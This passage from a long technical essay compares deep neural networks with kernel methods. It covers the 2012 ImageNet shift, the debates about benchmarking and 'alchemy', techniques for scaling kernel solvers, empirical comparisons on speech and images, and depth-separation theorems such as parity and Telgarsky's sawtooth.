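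Both approaches therefore used knowledge of images. The most important remaining difference was that AlexNet learned its features from the labels, but there were others. Krizhevsky trained the network for five to six days on two GPUs and enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, without which the network overfitted badly. The competition also tested only particular hand-designed features, so its results could not rule out a better fixed kernel.

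A computer-vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues remembers the presentation of the results in October 2012 as an earthquake. Li asked LeCun whether these networks were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun said they were exactly the same. That is nearly true of the overall design. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), the main change was size, from about 10,000 parameters in LeCun's 1989 network to 60 million in AlexNet. But AlexNet also used an activation function that made training several times faster, and a new technique called dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random units during training. Its eight layers started from random weights and were trained by backpropagation alone. Three years earlier, LeCun had doubted that this could work for more than a few layers.

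### SVMs as the last layer of a network

For two or three years after 2012, many vision systems combined deep networks with SVMs, as LeCun's group had done on NORB. In 2014 Ross Girshick and colleagues introduced R-CNN, which finds objects in a photograph by proposing about 2,000 regions, running each one through a network trained on ImageNet, and passing the resulting features to a linear SVM for each category. On PASCAL VOC, a smaller and older benchmark, its average precision was 54.2% with the SVMs and 50.9% with the network's own output layer. Part of this difference came from training the SVMs on a different choice of examples. By 2015 Girshick had a faster version in which the network's output layer did slightly better than SVMs, and he dropped them.

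*CNN Features off-the-shelf* (Ali Sharif Razavian and colleagues, 2014) used unchanged features from a network trained on ImageNet to train linear SVMs for a range of other tasks, such as identifying species of birds and flowers. These SVMs usually beat systems that specialists had tuned for each task. Networks had replaced hand-designed features before they replaced SVMs. The features were good enough that a linear SVM could separate the categories, so there was little need for the kernel trick.

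### Did networks win, or did the tests change?

Deep networks had won other contests before they won ImageNet. Schmidhuber's group won four computer-vision competitions between May 2011 and September 2012, but the field did not change course. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) ask why ImageNet had so much more influence.

Dotan and Milli argue that the 2012 result changed people's idea of progress as well as their opinion of networks. Deep networks tend to do best with a great deal of data and computing power, while SVMs and other methods often do better with little. PASCAL VOC had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010, while ImageNet had 1,000 categories and about 1.46 million images. When ImageNet first appeared, some researchers asked why anyone would attempt thousands of categories before a program could recognise one well. After 2012, many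 people took the value of huge datasets for granted. Dotan and Milli argue that judging methods with this much data and computing power favours deep learning, and that the choice has political consequences because it also favours organisations that can afford the hardware and collect the data.

The order of events limits how much this can explain. Li and Deng built ImageNet before deep networks were popular, and systems based on SVMs won its first two competitions, so a preference for deep learning cannot have produced the test that deep networks later won. The argument works better for the years after 2012, when the computing power used for leading results began to double about every three and a half months instead of every two years. Networks trained on ImageNet also did well on small benchmarks, as R-CNN and the off-the-shelf features showed, but someone still had to collect the large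 dataset first.

The sociologists Koch and Peterson put more weight on benchmarking, the practice of ranking methods by their accuracy on a shared dataset. The US defence research agency DARPA introduced it to speech recognition in 1987, after years when funders could not tell whether AI research was making progress. When a high score is the surest way to publish, the safest project is to improve slightly on the current best method. Koch and Peterson estimate that publications on deep learning began to rise sharply in 2013, while research on other methods stayed roughly level in a rapidly growing field. They call the resulting concentration on deep learning a monoculture.

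Benchmarking explains why the change was so fast, but not why networks came out ahead. SVMs had also become known for their benchmark results, and Koch and Peterson themselves say that several kinds of model coexisted during the first 25 years of benchmarking. To explain the outcome, they add that other methods could not exploit GPUs and large datasets as fully as networks could.

Sara Hooker named that idea in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), which argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were around for decades before there was a suitable chip, the GPU, which was developed for video games and can multiply large matrices quickly. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to detect cats. A year later, another team did comparable work with a few GPUs.

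The hardware lottery explains the timing well, since networks like AlexNet would have been impractical in 1998. It explains less convincingly why kernel methods lost, because computing a kernel matrix also consists largely of matrix multiplication, and on NORB the convolutional network beat the SVM on ordinary processors in about half the training time.

Cardon and colleagues describe the change as the end of a long dispute over how to judge a method. Supporters of SVMs kept objecting that neural networks were not convex. Neural-network researchers could not rebut this objection directly, so they argued that methods should be judged by how accurately they predict on large collections of real images, sounds and text. LeCun described the same change of standards in posts from July 2021, reproduced in New Savanna's *ML researchers* (2021). He joked that researchers in the late 1990s dismissed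 a method for being non-convex and lacking error bounds, and that by the early 2020s they would admit all of that and add, "But it works great!"

Cardon and colleagues have little evidence about SVMs, however. They quote three anonymous French researchers, who all took part in the revival of neural networks, and nobody from the kernel side. Their publication counts compare neural networks with symbolic AI, which relies on explicitly programmed rules, rather than with kernel methods. Their citation map even places Vapnik in the same community as LeCun and Hinton.

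The simplest explanation is that networks worked better, and the evidence supports this for image recognition in 2012. AlexNet beat the best hand-designed features by a wide margin, on a test that researchers using such features had accepted and had won twice. The sociological accounts are more useful for explaining what came next. After 2013, thousands of people worked on improving deep networks, and far fewer worked on the alternatives. Later comparisons between networks and kernel methods therefore also reflect how much work went into each.

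### The alchemy dispute

The argument over standards became public in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received the NIPS test-of-time award for *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, their 2007 paper on approximating a kernel with randomly drawn functions. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers relied on tricks that worked but that nobody understood. Alchemists also made real discoveries, but they believed that they could turn base metals into gold.

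In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers usually succeed before theorists can explain why, as with the telescope, which came before optics, and the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. He considered Rahimi's attitude dangerous because it had already done harm. By his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because the networks had no guarantees of convergence, even though there was ample evidence that they worked. The researchers had turned instead to convex methods, template matching and "even 1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the paper that had just won the award. LeCun compared this to losing car keys in one place and looking for them under a street light somewhere else.

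Koch and Peterson write that LeCun did not object to the word "alchemy" and that he questioned the usefulness of theory altogether. His reply contradicts both claims. He rejected the word, called understanding "a good thing", and mentioned a deep learning workshop for mathematicians that he was helping to organise.

LeCun's version of history is only partly right. Convolutional networks matched or beat SVMs on digits throughout the 1990s, and he had good reason to complain that people ignored this. But a computer-vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that only about five laboratories in the world could get such networks to work. For everyone else, the lack of guarantees was a practical problem as well as a theoretical one, because they had no way of knowing what to fix when training failed. The same researcher recalls that LeCun used to blame his networks' unimpressive results on a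 shortage of data. ImageNet suggests he was right, but nobody could have checked this before such a dataset existed.

In his conciliatory *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were important and denied that he wanted mathematics for its own sake. He asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems", so that newcomers could learn what experts like LeCun knew by intuition. The next year he and several colleagues made concrete proposals, which Live Science's *Google AI Expert* describes. One was to remove the parts of a new system one at a time and test whether it still works. LeCun's group had done something close to this in 2009, when it left the filters of a convolutional network untrained and found that the network kept most of its accuracy on Caltech-101.

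## Are kernel methods unable to handle large datasets?

Rahimi and Recht won their 2017 award for a paper that responded to a common complaint about kernel methods, that they do not scale. The complaint can mean that training and prediction require too much computing power or memory, that a kernel method gains less accuracy than a network from each added example, or that there is too little good software for large problems.

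### The cost of an exact solution

The usual way to solve the equations of kernel ridge regression starts by storing the whole kernel matrix. For a million training examples, the matrix has 10¹² entries, which fill 8 terabytes in double precision (8 bytes each). The standard direct method then takes about n³/3 operations, where n is the number of examples. A processor that performs ten trillion operations a second would need about nine hours, if it had room for the matrix. With ten million examples, the matrix would fill 800 terabytes and the calculation would take more than a year.

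Stochastic gradient descent on a network does not use such a matrix. In a fully connected network, each training example requires about six operations per weight, two to compute the output and four for backpropagation. One pass through a million examples with ten million weights therefore takes about 6 × 10¹³ operations, or six seconds on the same processor, and a hundred passes take ten minutes. With ten times as many examples, each pass takes ten times as long. In practice, the computation grows faster than this because people usually train larger networks on larger datasets. They can choose the network's size, however, whereas exact kernel regression always has one coefficient per example.

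In practice, direct methods run out of memory before they become too slow. *GPU-Enabled Large-Scale Optimization Using Randomized Linear Algebra* (Rathore, Frangella and colleagues, 2026) puts their limit at about 10,000 examples. A large machine can handle more, since the kernel matrix for 100,000 examples takes up 80 gigabytes, but even that is far fewer examples than ImageNet contains.

Prediction also takes a lot of computation. An exact kernel predictor compares each new input with every training example, so with a million examples and inputs of 1,000 numbers, one prediction takes about two billion operations. The network with ten million weights needs 20 million, however many examples it was trained on. SVMs reduce the computation by setting some coefficients to zero, which leaves only the support vectors to compare against, but their number typically grows in proportion to n. The problem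 remains with modern solvers. When Vitale and colleagues tested ASkotch, a solver that keeps all of the training examples, on 917 million taxi journeys, it could not finish making predictions for about 200 million new journeys within 24 hours.

### Random features

Rahimi and Recht avoided the kernel matrix by going back to explicit features. Their method applies to shift-invariant kernels, which depend only on the difference x − x′, as the Gaussian kernel does. Bochner's theorem, a result from the 1930s, states that a continuous function of this difference is a kernel exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure. In other words, the kernel is a mixture of waves of different frequencies ω, none of which has a negative weight. If k(x, x) = 1, the weights add up to 1 and form a probability distribution p(ω), so that

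k(x, x′) = E[cos(ω·(x − x′))]

where E is the average over frequencies drawn from p. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, p is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ in each coordinate.

Sampling can estimate an average. The method draws D frequencies ωᵢ from p and D shifts bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2π, and computes the features

zᵢ(x) = √(2/D) cos(ωᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The inner product z(x)·z(x′) is then close to k(x, x′). This follows from the identity 2 cos(A + b) cos(B + b) = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B + 2b), whose last term averages to zero over the random shift b. The remaining term, cos(A − B), is the cosine in Bochner's formula.

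A linear model trained on these D features approximates the kernel method. Solving for its weights takes time of order nD² instead of n³, and prediction time no longer depends on n. With a million examples and 10,000 features, the time for the main calculation drops from hours to seconds. The features don't need to stay in memory. *Bernstein-Schur Kernels* (2026) reports an experiment in which a program trained on 10.5 million simulated particle collisions by computing the features for one batch at a time and then discarding them.

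The drawback of random features is slow convergence. The error in each kernel value shrinks only as 1/√D, where D is the number of features, so halving the error takes four times as many features. Avron, Sindhwani and colleagues (2014), in *Quasi-Monte Carlo Feature Maps for Shift-Invariant Kernels*, noted that the best accuracy on some important datasets required a very large number of random features. They proposed spreading the frequencies more evenly than random sampling does, so that fewer features would be enough.

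A random-feature model is also a neural network with one hidden layer, a cosine activation function, and fixed first-layer weights. Approximating a kernel this way reduces computation but does not enable the model to learn features.

### Nyström centres and preconditioning

The Nyström method instead keeps the kernel and limits the predictor to m randomly chosen training examples, called centres. The predictor is a weighted sum of m kernel values, and its coefficients solve

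(Kₙₘᵀ Kₙₘ + λn Kₘₘ)a = Kₙₘᵀ y

where Kₙₘ holds the kernel values between all n examples and the m centres, and Kₘₘ those between the centres. This is a system of m equations instead of n. All n examples still influence the answer, because the squared error covers every one of them. According to *Make the most of what you have* (2025), such methods go back at least to work on scattered data in the 1980s.

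Theory suggests that few centres are enough. Under standard assumptions, the expected error of exact kernel ridge regression approaches the lowest its RKHS allows at a rate of 1/√n. Rudi, Carratino and Rosasco (2017), in *FALKON*, explain that for large classes of problems the Nyström method has the same rate with about √n centres, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million examples, √n is only 1,000, but the number of centres needed also depends on constants. With the constants in one of the paper's theorems, it would take about 840,000 centres to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that FALKON converges quickly on a million examples. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and people use far fewer centres.

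The next improvement is to solve the system iteratively. An iterative solver improves a guess step by step, and each step only multiplies the matrix by a vector. The solver can therefore compute the kernel values one block of examples at a time and discard each block after using it. But kernel matrices have a few very large eigenvalues and many tiny ones. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it makes little progress along the flat ones. Rudi and colleagues estimate that it needs about √n log n steps to predict well, or roughly 14,000 for a million examples.

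A preconditioner is a change of variables that makes all directions about equally steep. Building the ideal one would require solving the original problem, so Rudi and colleagues' algorithm, Falkon, approximates it. The slowest part of the system to compute is Kₙₘᵀ Kₙₘ, a sum over all n examples. Falkon estimates this sum from the centres alone, as (n/m)Kₘₘ², and uses the estimate only to build the preconditioner. The solver still uses all the data, so a rough estimate affects its speed more than its answer. The number of steps falls to about log n, or 14 for a million examples.

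The table gives the costs that Rudi and colleagues derive for reaching the 1/√n rate, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Training time | Memory | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, direct solution | n³ | n² | n |
| Exact, preconditioned iterations | n² | n | n |
| Nyström or random features | n² | n | √n |
| Falkon | n√n | n | √n |

*Kernel methods through the roof* (Meanti, Carratino and colleagues, 2020) adapted Falkon to GPUs and trained it on datasets of up to about a billion examples. The remaining obstacle was the preconditioner, an m by m matrix that takes 150 gigabytes when m, the number of centres, is 200,000.

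The EigenPro solvers reduce the computing resources needed in another way. They use stochastic gradient descent, which handles a batch of examples at a time, and correct only for the directions with the largest eigenvalues. EigenPro 1 and 2 keep one coefficient per training example. EigenPro 3 separates the number of centres from the number of examples, but has to project each update back onto the functions that the centres can express. EigenPro 4 saves time by projecting only occasionally. However, stochastic steps converge more slowly than Falkon's.

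BLOKS, which Vitale and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps Falkon's solver but divides the centres into blocks. It builds a small Falkon preconditioner for each block and ignores the interactions between blocks, so its memory use depends on block size rather than the total number of centres. In their tests on HIGGS, a set of about ten million simulated particle collisions, Falkon ran out of memory beyond 100,000 centres and EigenPro 4 beyond 500,000, while BLOKS reached 3.2 million.

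The extra centres only slightly improved accuracy, measured by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen signal event above a randomly chosen background event. BLOKS reached an AUC of 0.8232 in 52 minutes with 200,000 centres, and 0.8277 in almost 15 hours with 3.2 million. Falkon reached 0.8194 in seven minutes. On the taxi data, the two methods had nearly equal errors, but Falkon trained in two hours and BLOKS in five.

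Computing time is therefore no longer a general reason to rule out kernel methods on large datasets. A direct exact solution still takes too long, and computing time remains a serious problem for kernels whose individual values are slow to compute. But Vitale and colleagues compared BLOKS only with other kernel solvers, so their results don't show whether a kernel method that can process a billion examples learns as much from them as a network would.

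### Speech and images, 2014 to 2019

The first large comparisons used random features. *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods to Be As Good As Deep Neural Nets* (Lu, May and colleagues, 2016; first circulated in 2014) compared kernel models with fully connected networks trained on the same data. The speech tasks used about 20 hours of telephone conversations in each language. The models assigned each short, overlapping frame of audio to one of 1,000 sound categories, and a separate system then turned their probabilities into text. The table gives the better test result for each type of model.

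| Task | Training examples | Random features | Kernel error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST with distorted copies) | 6.75 million | 150,000 | 0.85% | 0.69% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 40,000 | 4 million | 42.2% | 43.3% |
| Bengali speech | 7.7 million | up to 400,000 | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| Cantonese speech | 7.5 million | 150,000–200,000 | 65.7% | 66.3% |

The results were close throughout, with a difference on digits of 16 images out of 10,000. Training times were also similar, excluding pretraining. On Bengali, a kernel model with 25,000 features took fewer than 20 passes of 15 minutes each, while a network took about 10 passes of 28 minutes each, after 12 hours of pretraining. Lu and colleagues also had fewer settings to adjust for the kernel models, while they often had to train hundreds of networks to choose one.

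The photographs are the weakest part of the comparison. An error rate above 40% is poor for CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of object. Convolutional networks do much better, but Lu and colleagues left them out because they build in knowledge of images, which neither tested method had. The comparison therefore shows that kernel methods can match one type of network, but this wasn't the type people used for photographs. The four million features were also a hundred times the number of training images. An exact kernel matrix for 40,000 images fits in 13 gigabytes, so the approximation had lost its main advantage.

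In March 2016, Lu, Guo and colleagues added a harder speech test in *A Comparison Between Deep Neural Nets and Kernel Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition*, using 45 hours of English broadcast news with 16 million training frames and 5,000 categories. The kernel model classified 51.2% of the frames correctly, compared with 50.8% and 52.7% for two networks. But once the rest of the system had turned the predictions into text, the kernel model had a higher word error rate, at 18.6% compared with 16.7% and 16.6% for the networks.

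Their proposed explanation is that the networks were more confident. A model has low entropy when it puts most of its probability on a few categories. Networks had lower entropy than kernel models that assigned about the same probability to the correct category, which probably made it easier for the rest of the system to settle on a word. Choosing when to stop training by a measure that also rewarded low entropy reduced the word error rate to 17.5% for the kernel model and 16.1% for the network.

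In *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition* (2019), May, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap. They used a similar stopping rule and added a linear bottleneck, which replaces the large matrix of output weights with a product of two smaller ones. They also selected random features over 50 rounds. In each round, they trained a model briefly, kept the features with the largest weights and replaced the rest.

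| Test set | Kernel error | Network error |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| Broadcast news | 11.6% | 11.7% |
| Cantonese | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| TIMIT (read English sentences) | 20.4% | 20.5% |

On TIMIT, a kernel model that Huang and colleagues built in 2014 had an error rate of 21.3%, compared with 20.5% for their network. The networks still led on entropy, since the lowest entropy of any network was below the lowest of any kernel model on all four datasets.

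These improved models are no longer kernel methods in the strict sense. Feature selection uses the labels, so the kernel is not fixed in advance, and the bottleneck makes the training problem non-convex. But even without feature selection, the best kernel models were at most 0.7 percentage points behind the best networks on the development data, and on TIMIT they were ahead.

By 2019 fully connected networks were no longer the best for speech. The leading systems combined convolutional networks with recurrent ones, which carry information from one moment to the next. May and colleagues left it to future work to design kernels that exploit the structure of speech.

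### Accuracy gained per added example

Testing whether kernel methods can match convolutional networks requires a kernel that builds in similar knowledge of images. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, used kernels derived mathematically from network architectures, including convolutional ones. The best of these, the Myrtle kernel, comes from a ten-layer convolutional network with pooling. Its error on CIFAR-10 is about 10%, compared with 40% for a Gaussian kernel. But computing its kernel matrix for CIFAR-10 takes about 300 hours of GPU time, compared with less than a minute for the Gaussian kernel.

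These values take too much computation for an iterative solver to recalculate them at every step. Adlam and colleagues therefore calculated each value once, spread the work over many GPUs and stored the results. For five million examples, the stored matrix took up about 100 terabytes, even though its symmetry meant they needed only half of it. They then solved the equations iteratively across many machines.

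With 1.6 million examples, the Nyström method and three other approximations were all clearly less accurate than the full-matrix solution, even with 50,000 centres or blocks of 50,000 examples. Since 50,000 is about 40 times √n, the theoretical rate was a poor guide to what this problem needed.

The large datasets came from CIFAR-5m, a collection of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. Adlam and colleagues found that, beyond the smallest datasets, the error followed a power law: each doubling of the data divided it by about the same factor. This continued over four to five orders of magnitude without levelling off. The factor was larger for the more complex convolutional kernels than for the fully connected one, so how much a kernel method gains from more data depends heavily on the kernel.

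After training on 1.6 million of the synthetic images, the Myrtle kernel classified 89.5% of new ones correctly. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network trained on the same collection, classified 89.4% correctly.

On real photographs, the network was more accurate. Adlam and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set to a million images by adding altered copies, and the Myrtle kernel reached 91.2%, a record for a kernel method at the time. A trained network with the Myrtle architecture, also using altered copies, reached 96.0%, with fewer than half as many errors. The network's advantage is even clearer with a simpler convolutional architecture that has no pooling. Its kernel reached 83.4% on the real test images after training on five million synthetic ones, while the corresponding network reached 85.6% after training on only the 50,000 real images and altered copies of them. The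 kernel was therefore less accurate despite having a hundred times as many synthetic images as there were real ones, though synthetic images are not perfect substitutes for real ones.

A weaker version of this part of the complaint is therefore true. Kernel methods keep improving with more data, but on images they have usually needed more of it than a comparable network, perhaps because the network also uses the data to improve its features. Evidence from other fields is more mixed. A convolutional kernel was used to predict how mutations affect a viral protein, with datasets of 82,000 to 284,000 examples. It beat the best published results on three of six tests and fell short on the other three.

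### Software and hardware

The complaint about engineering support has held up best. Standard kernel solvers need a lot of memory for each operation, while GPUs do arithmetic quickly but have little memory. When Meanti and colleagues adapted Falkon in 2020, they had to write their own basic matrix operations to handle data too large for a GPU, because the main deep-learning libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow, did not include them.

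In September 2026 Rathore and colleagues still described a significant gap between the best algorithms for such problems and the software available to practitioners, and released a package to help close it. Vitale and colleagues found similar gaps in the software when they tested BLOKS against other solvers. Two of those solvers lacked the Matérn kernel, a standard alternative to the Gaussian. ASkotch handled only two classes at a time, so sorting pictures of clothing into ten categories meant training ten separate models, which took an hour, compared with 14 seconds for BLOKS.

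Images of ordinary size would be hard to process even with good software. For kernels with pooling, such as Myrtle, the number of operations needed to compare two images grows with the square of the number of pixels. Adlam and colleagues calculated that comparing ImageNet photographs at the usual resolution would take 2,401 times as much computation as comparing CIFAR-10 images.

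## Does depth let networks represent functions that kernels cannot?

More data helps a kernel method only if its kernel can represent the pattern in the data. The Gaussian kernel can in principle, because it is universal, meaning that it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, as can a network with one hidden layer. However, Eldan and Shamir (2015) point out in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* that the number of units such a network needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

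A kernel method can approximate some functions that are not in the kernel's RKHS. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) proves that every function in the Gaussian kernel's RKHS is real analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. A real analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere, so the Gaussian RKHS excludes the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A Gaussian kernel method can still approximate a ReLU arbitrarily closely, but the norm of its predictor grows without limit as the approximation improves, so the usual penalty on the norm discourages close approximations.

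The useful question is therefore how efficiently each family represents a given function. In 2007, Bengio and LeCun argued against kernel machines with two claims about efficiency, one about shallowness and one about locality.

### Shallow circuits and shallow networks

Bengio and LeCun took the shallowness argument from the theory of logic circuits. Their main example is parity, which extends XOR to d bits. Parity is +1 if an even number of the bits are 1, and −1 otherwise. A chain of d − 1 XOR gates computes it, and arranging the gates as a tree reduces the depth to about log₂ d layers. A circuit with one layer of AND gates feeding an OR gate needs a separate AND gate for each input it should accept, or 2ᵈ⁻¹ in total. For 30 bits, that is 537 million AND gates, compared with 29 XOR gates.

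In the 1980s Johan Håstad proved more generally that, for every depth k, some functions can be computed with few gates by a circuit of depth k + 1 but require exponentially many gates at depth k. The theorem supplies hard examples at every depth but does not show that they are typical, so it does not prove Bengio and LeCun's conclusion that most functions with a compact deep representation have no compact shallow one.

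A bigger problem with applying these theorems to machine learning is that a unit in a neural network adds up its inputs, which an AND or OR gate cannot do, and addition makes parity easy. Eldan and Shamir describe a network with a single hidden layer in which unit i outputs 1 if at least i of the bits are 1. The output weights alternate between +1 and −1. If three bits are 1, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if two are, it is 1 − 1 = 0. This network needs only about d hidden units, whereas the shallow logic circuit needed 2ᵈ⁻¹ gates. Bengio and LeCun listed a similar solution in their chapter. Parity is therefore a poor example of what shallow networks cannot do, but it is still a good test of the Gaussian kernel.

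### Parity with a Gaussian kernel

The possible inputs to d-bit parity are the corners of a d-dimensional cube. Bengio, Olivier Delalleau and Nicolas Le Roux proved that a weighted sum of Gaussians, with or without an added constant, must have at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ nonzero weights to compute parity if the Gaussians all have the same width and are centred on corners of the cube.

With two bits, the theorem requires two Gaussians. Let q be the kernel value for two corners that differ in one bit. Corners that differ in j bits then have the value qʲ. A single Gaussian takes the value 1 at its own corner, q at the two neighbouring corners and q² at the opposite one. Parity gives its own corner and the opposite one the same label, but q lies between 1 and q², so adding a constant cannot give all four corners the right sign. Two Gaussians, on (0, 0) and (1, 1), add up to 1 + q² at each of those corners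 and to 2q at the other two. The difference, (1 − q)², is positive, so adding a suitable constant gives every corner the right sign.

The same construction works for any number of bits d. With one Gaussian on every even corner, the total at even corners exceeds the total at odd corners by (1 − q)ᵈ. This takes four Gaussians for three bits, 512 for ten bits and 537 million for thirty.

A short calculation shows why no smaller number will do. Suppose that a predictor has the right sign at every corner. Inverting the kernel matrix of the 2ᵈ corners gives the weight on corner x as

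α(x) = p(x)A(x) − b/(1 + q)ᵈ

where p(x) is the parity of x and A(x) is a positive number. If b is zero or negative, the weight on every even corner must be positive. If b is zero or positive, the weight on every odd corner must be negative. Either way, at least half of the weights are nonzero.

A kernel method centres its Gaussians on training examples, so to represent the parity of d bits it needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ examples, half of all possible inputs. With fewer, it can do worse than guessing. Bengio and LeCun report that an SVM trained on some of the inputs may predict roughly the opposite of parity on the rest. This happens because an input's nearest neighbours differ from it in one bit, so they all have the opposite label.

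The exponential requirement comes from centring the Gaussians on the training examples. Bengio and LeCun note that d + 1 Gaussians are enough if their centres can be anywhere. The centres can lie on the cube's main diagonal, where a point's distance to a corner depends only on how many of the corner's bits are 1. That number has d + 1 possible values, and d + 1 Gaussians with different centres on the diagonal can produce any chosen output for each value. The model is still shallow, but training now has to find its centres, as in a neural network.

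### Functions with many ups and downs

Parity is an artificial problem, so Bengio and LeCun also looked at functions of continuous inputs. Along any straight line, a sum of k Gaussians of the same width can change sign at most 2k times. So if a line crosses the boundary between two classes 19 times, a Gaussian kernel method needs at least 10 terms to reproduce that boundary, even if the boundary is a regular wave with a short formula.

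Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that if most of the examples lie far from a winding boundary, a straight one may classify them just as well, and two Gaussians can produce a straight boundary. The argument therefore matters only if real tasks involve many changes that a classifier has to follow. They thought vision tasks do. When a letter W moves sideways across an image, a pixel in its lower half changes from white to black and back four times. Two copies of a letter U a few pixels apart can differ in more pixels than a U and an O in the same place.

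A template matcher that compares whole images needs many more templates when the images combine several parts. Suppose an image contains two small motifs, each of which can appear in any of 1,000 positions. The matcher needs a million templates to cover every combination, while a network can use 1,000 local detectors for each motif, or 2,000 in all. Bengio and LeCun wrote that they knew of no kernel that handled such combinations efficiently.

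### A different kernel for the same problem

The parity theorem applies to one kernel, and a kernel method can use others. If the bits are written as −1 and +1, the parity of a fixed set of bits is their product, possibly with a change of sign. The function

k(x, x′) = (x₁x₂⋯x_d)(x₁′x₂′⋯x_d′)

is a valid kernel with a single feature, the product of all d bits. A kernel method that uses it learns parity from one training example. The same trick works for any function g, because g(x)g(x′) is always a valid kernel. No individual function is therefore hard for every kernel. A proof that kernels fail has to fix the kernel in advance or require it to handle a whole family of functions.

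*The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) extends the hardness of parity beyond the Gaussian to every rotation-invariant kernel, meaning one that depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. This includes kernels that aren't local, such as polynomial kernels. With any such kernel, products of the same number of bits are equally easy to learn, and shorter products are easier than longer ones when both lengths are even or both are odd. Parity, the product of all d bits, is the hardest among about half of the 2ᵈ possible products, so learning it takes exponentially many examples.

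The product kernel works because its designer knows which bits matter. Without that knowledge, a kernel method needs close to 2ᵈ examples to guarantee a small error on every parity, according to *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025).

### Depth separation

Håstad's theorem was about logic gates, but later researchers proved similar results for neural networks. A depth separation is a proof that some function needs far fewer units in a deeper network than in a shallower one. The best-known example comes from Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, and it starts from a tent-shaped function on the interval from 0 to 1:

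m(z) = 2z if z ≤ 1/2, and m(z) = 2(1 − z) otherwise

Three ReLU units in two layers compute m, a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding its output into a second copy of m produces two narrower tents, because the first copy's output covers the whole interval from 0 to 1 once on the way up and once on the way down. Each further copy doubles the number of tents, so n copies produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ⁻¹ peaks.

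With 20 copies, the network has 60 units in 40 layers, and its output has 524,288 peaks. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU adds at most one bend to the graph, so reproducing this sawtooth exactly takes more than a million units.

A shallow network cannot even approximate the sawtooth well. Telgarsky proves this by counting how often a function crosses the height 1/2. A ReLU network with U units in L layers crosses it at most 2(2U/L)ᴸ times along any line. Adding layers increases the exponent, while adding units increases only the base. Between two crossings, the shallow network's function stays on one side of 1/2 while the sawtooth goes up and down many times, so it is on the wrong side for about half of the sawtooth's peaks and troughs.

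For every whole number k, the full theorem gives a function that a ReLU network computes with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units. Any network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units differs from this function by at least 1/64 on average. For k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, while a 20-layer network has an average error of at least 1/64 even with a million units. For k = 10, however, the theorem rules out only networks with up to 1,024 units, fewer than the 3,012 in the deep network, so it does not show that the deep network needs fewer units than a shallow one. A version in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) needs a smaller difference in depth, about L² layers compared with L.

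Eldan and Shamir proved that adding a second hidden layer can reduce the width needed to approximate a function from exponential to polynomial in the number of inputs, d. Their function depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate the squared distance in the first, by adding up approximations of the squares of the d inputs, and then apply a function of one variable in the second. This requires a width that grows as d^4.75. With one hidden layer, the width has to grow exponentially with d to bring the squared error below a fixed constant.

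The proof uses Fourier analysis. The output of a unit in the first hidden layer varies along only one direction in the input space, so its frequencies all lie on a line through the origin. Weighting by the input distribution that Eldan and Shamir chose widens each line into a narrow tube. Their target function has much of its energy at high frequencies, spread equally over all directions. In high dimensions, covering those directions takes exponentially many tubes.

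Both theorems compare deep networks with shallow networks, not with kernel methods. The sign-change limit does give a similar result for the Gaussian kernel. The sawtooth with 524,288 peaks crosses the height 1/2 about a million times, so a Gaussian kernel method needs at least 524,288 terms to reproduce those crossings. But a kernel whose only feature is the sawtooth would again need just one example.

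### Functions that deep networks can represent but not learn

The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes such results as solid theoretical justification for deep architectures. The results prove that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied this problem with fractals. One is the Cantor set, made by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. Positive examples come from the remaining pieces and negative examples from the gaps. A deep network can fold the pieces on top of one another and treat them all alike, so it needs only about n layers of fixed width, while a shallow network needs exponentially many units.

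Training the deep network fails if all of the negative examples come from the gaps made in the last round. The pieces that contained those gaps are so short that the bends in a randomly initialised network almost certainly fall outside them. The network's function is then a straight line across each piece, and the contributions of the positive and negative examples to the gradient cancel. Because the gradient is zero, gradient descent doesn't change the weights, and the error rate stays at 50%.

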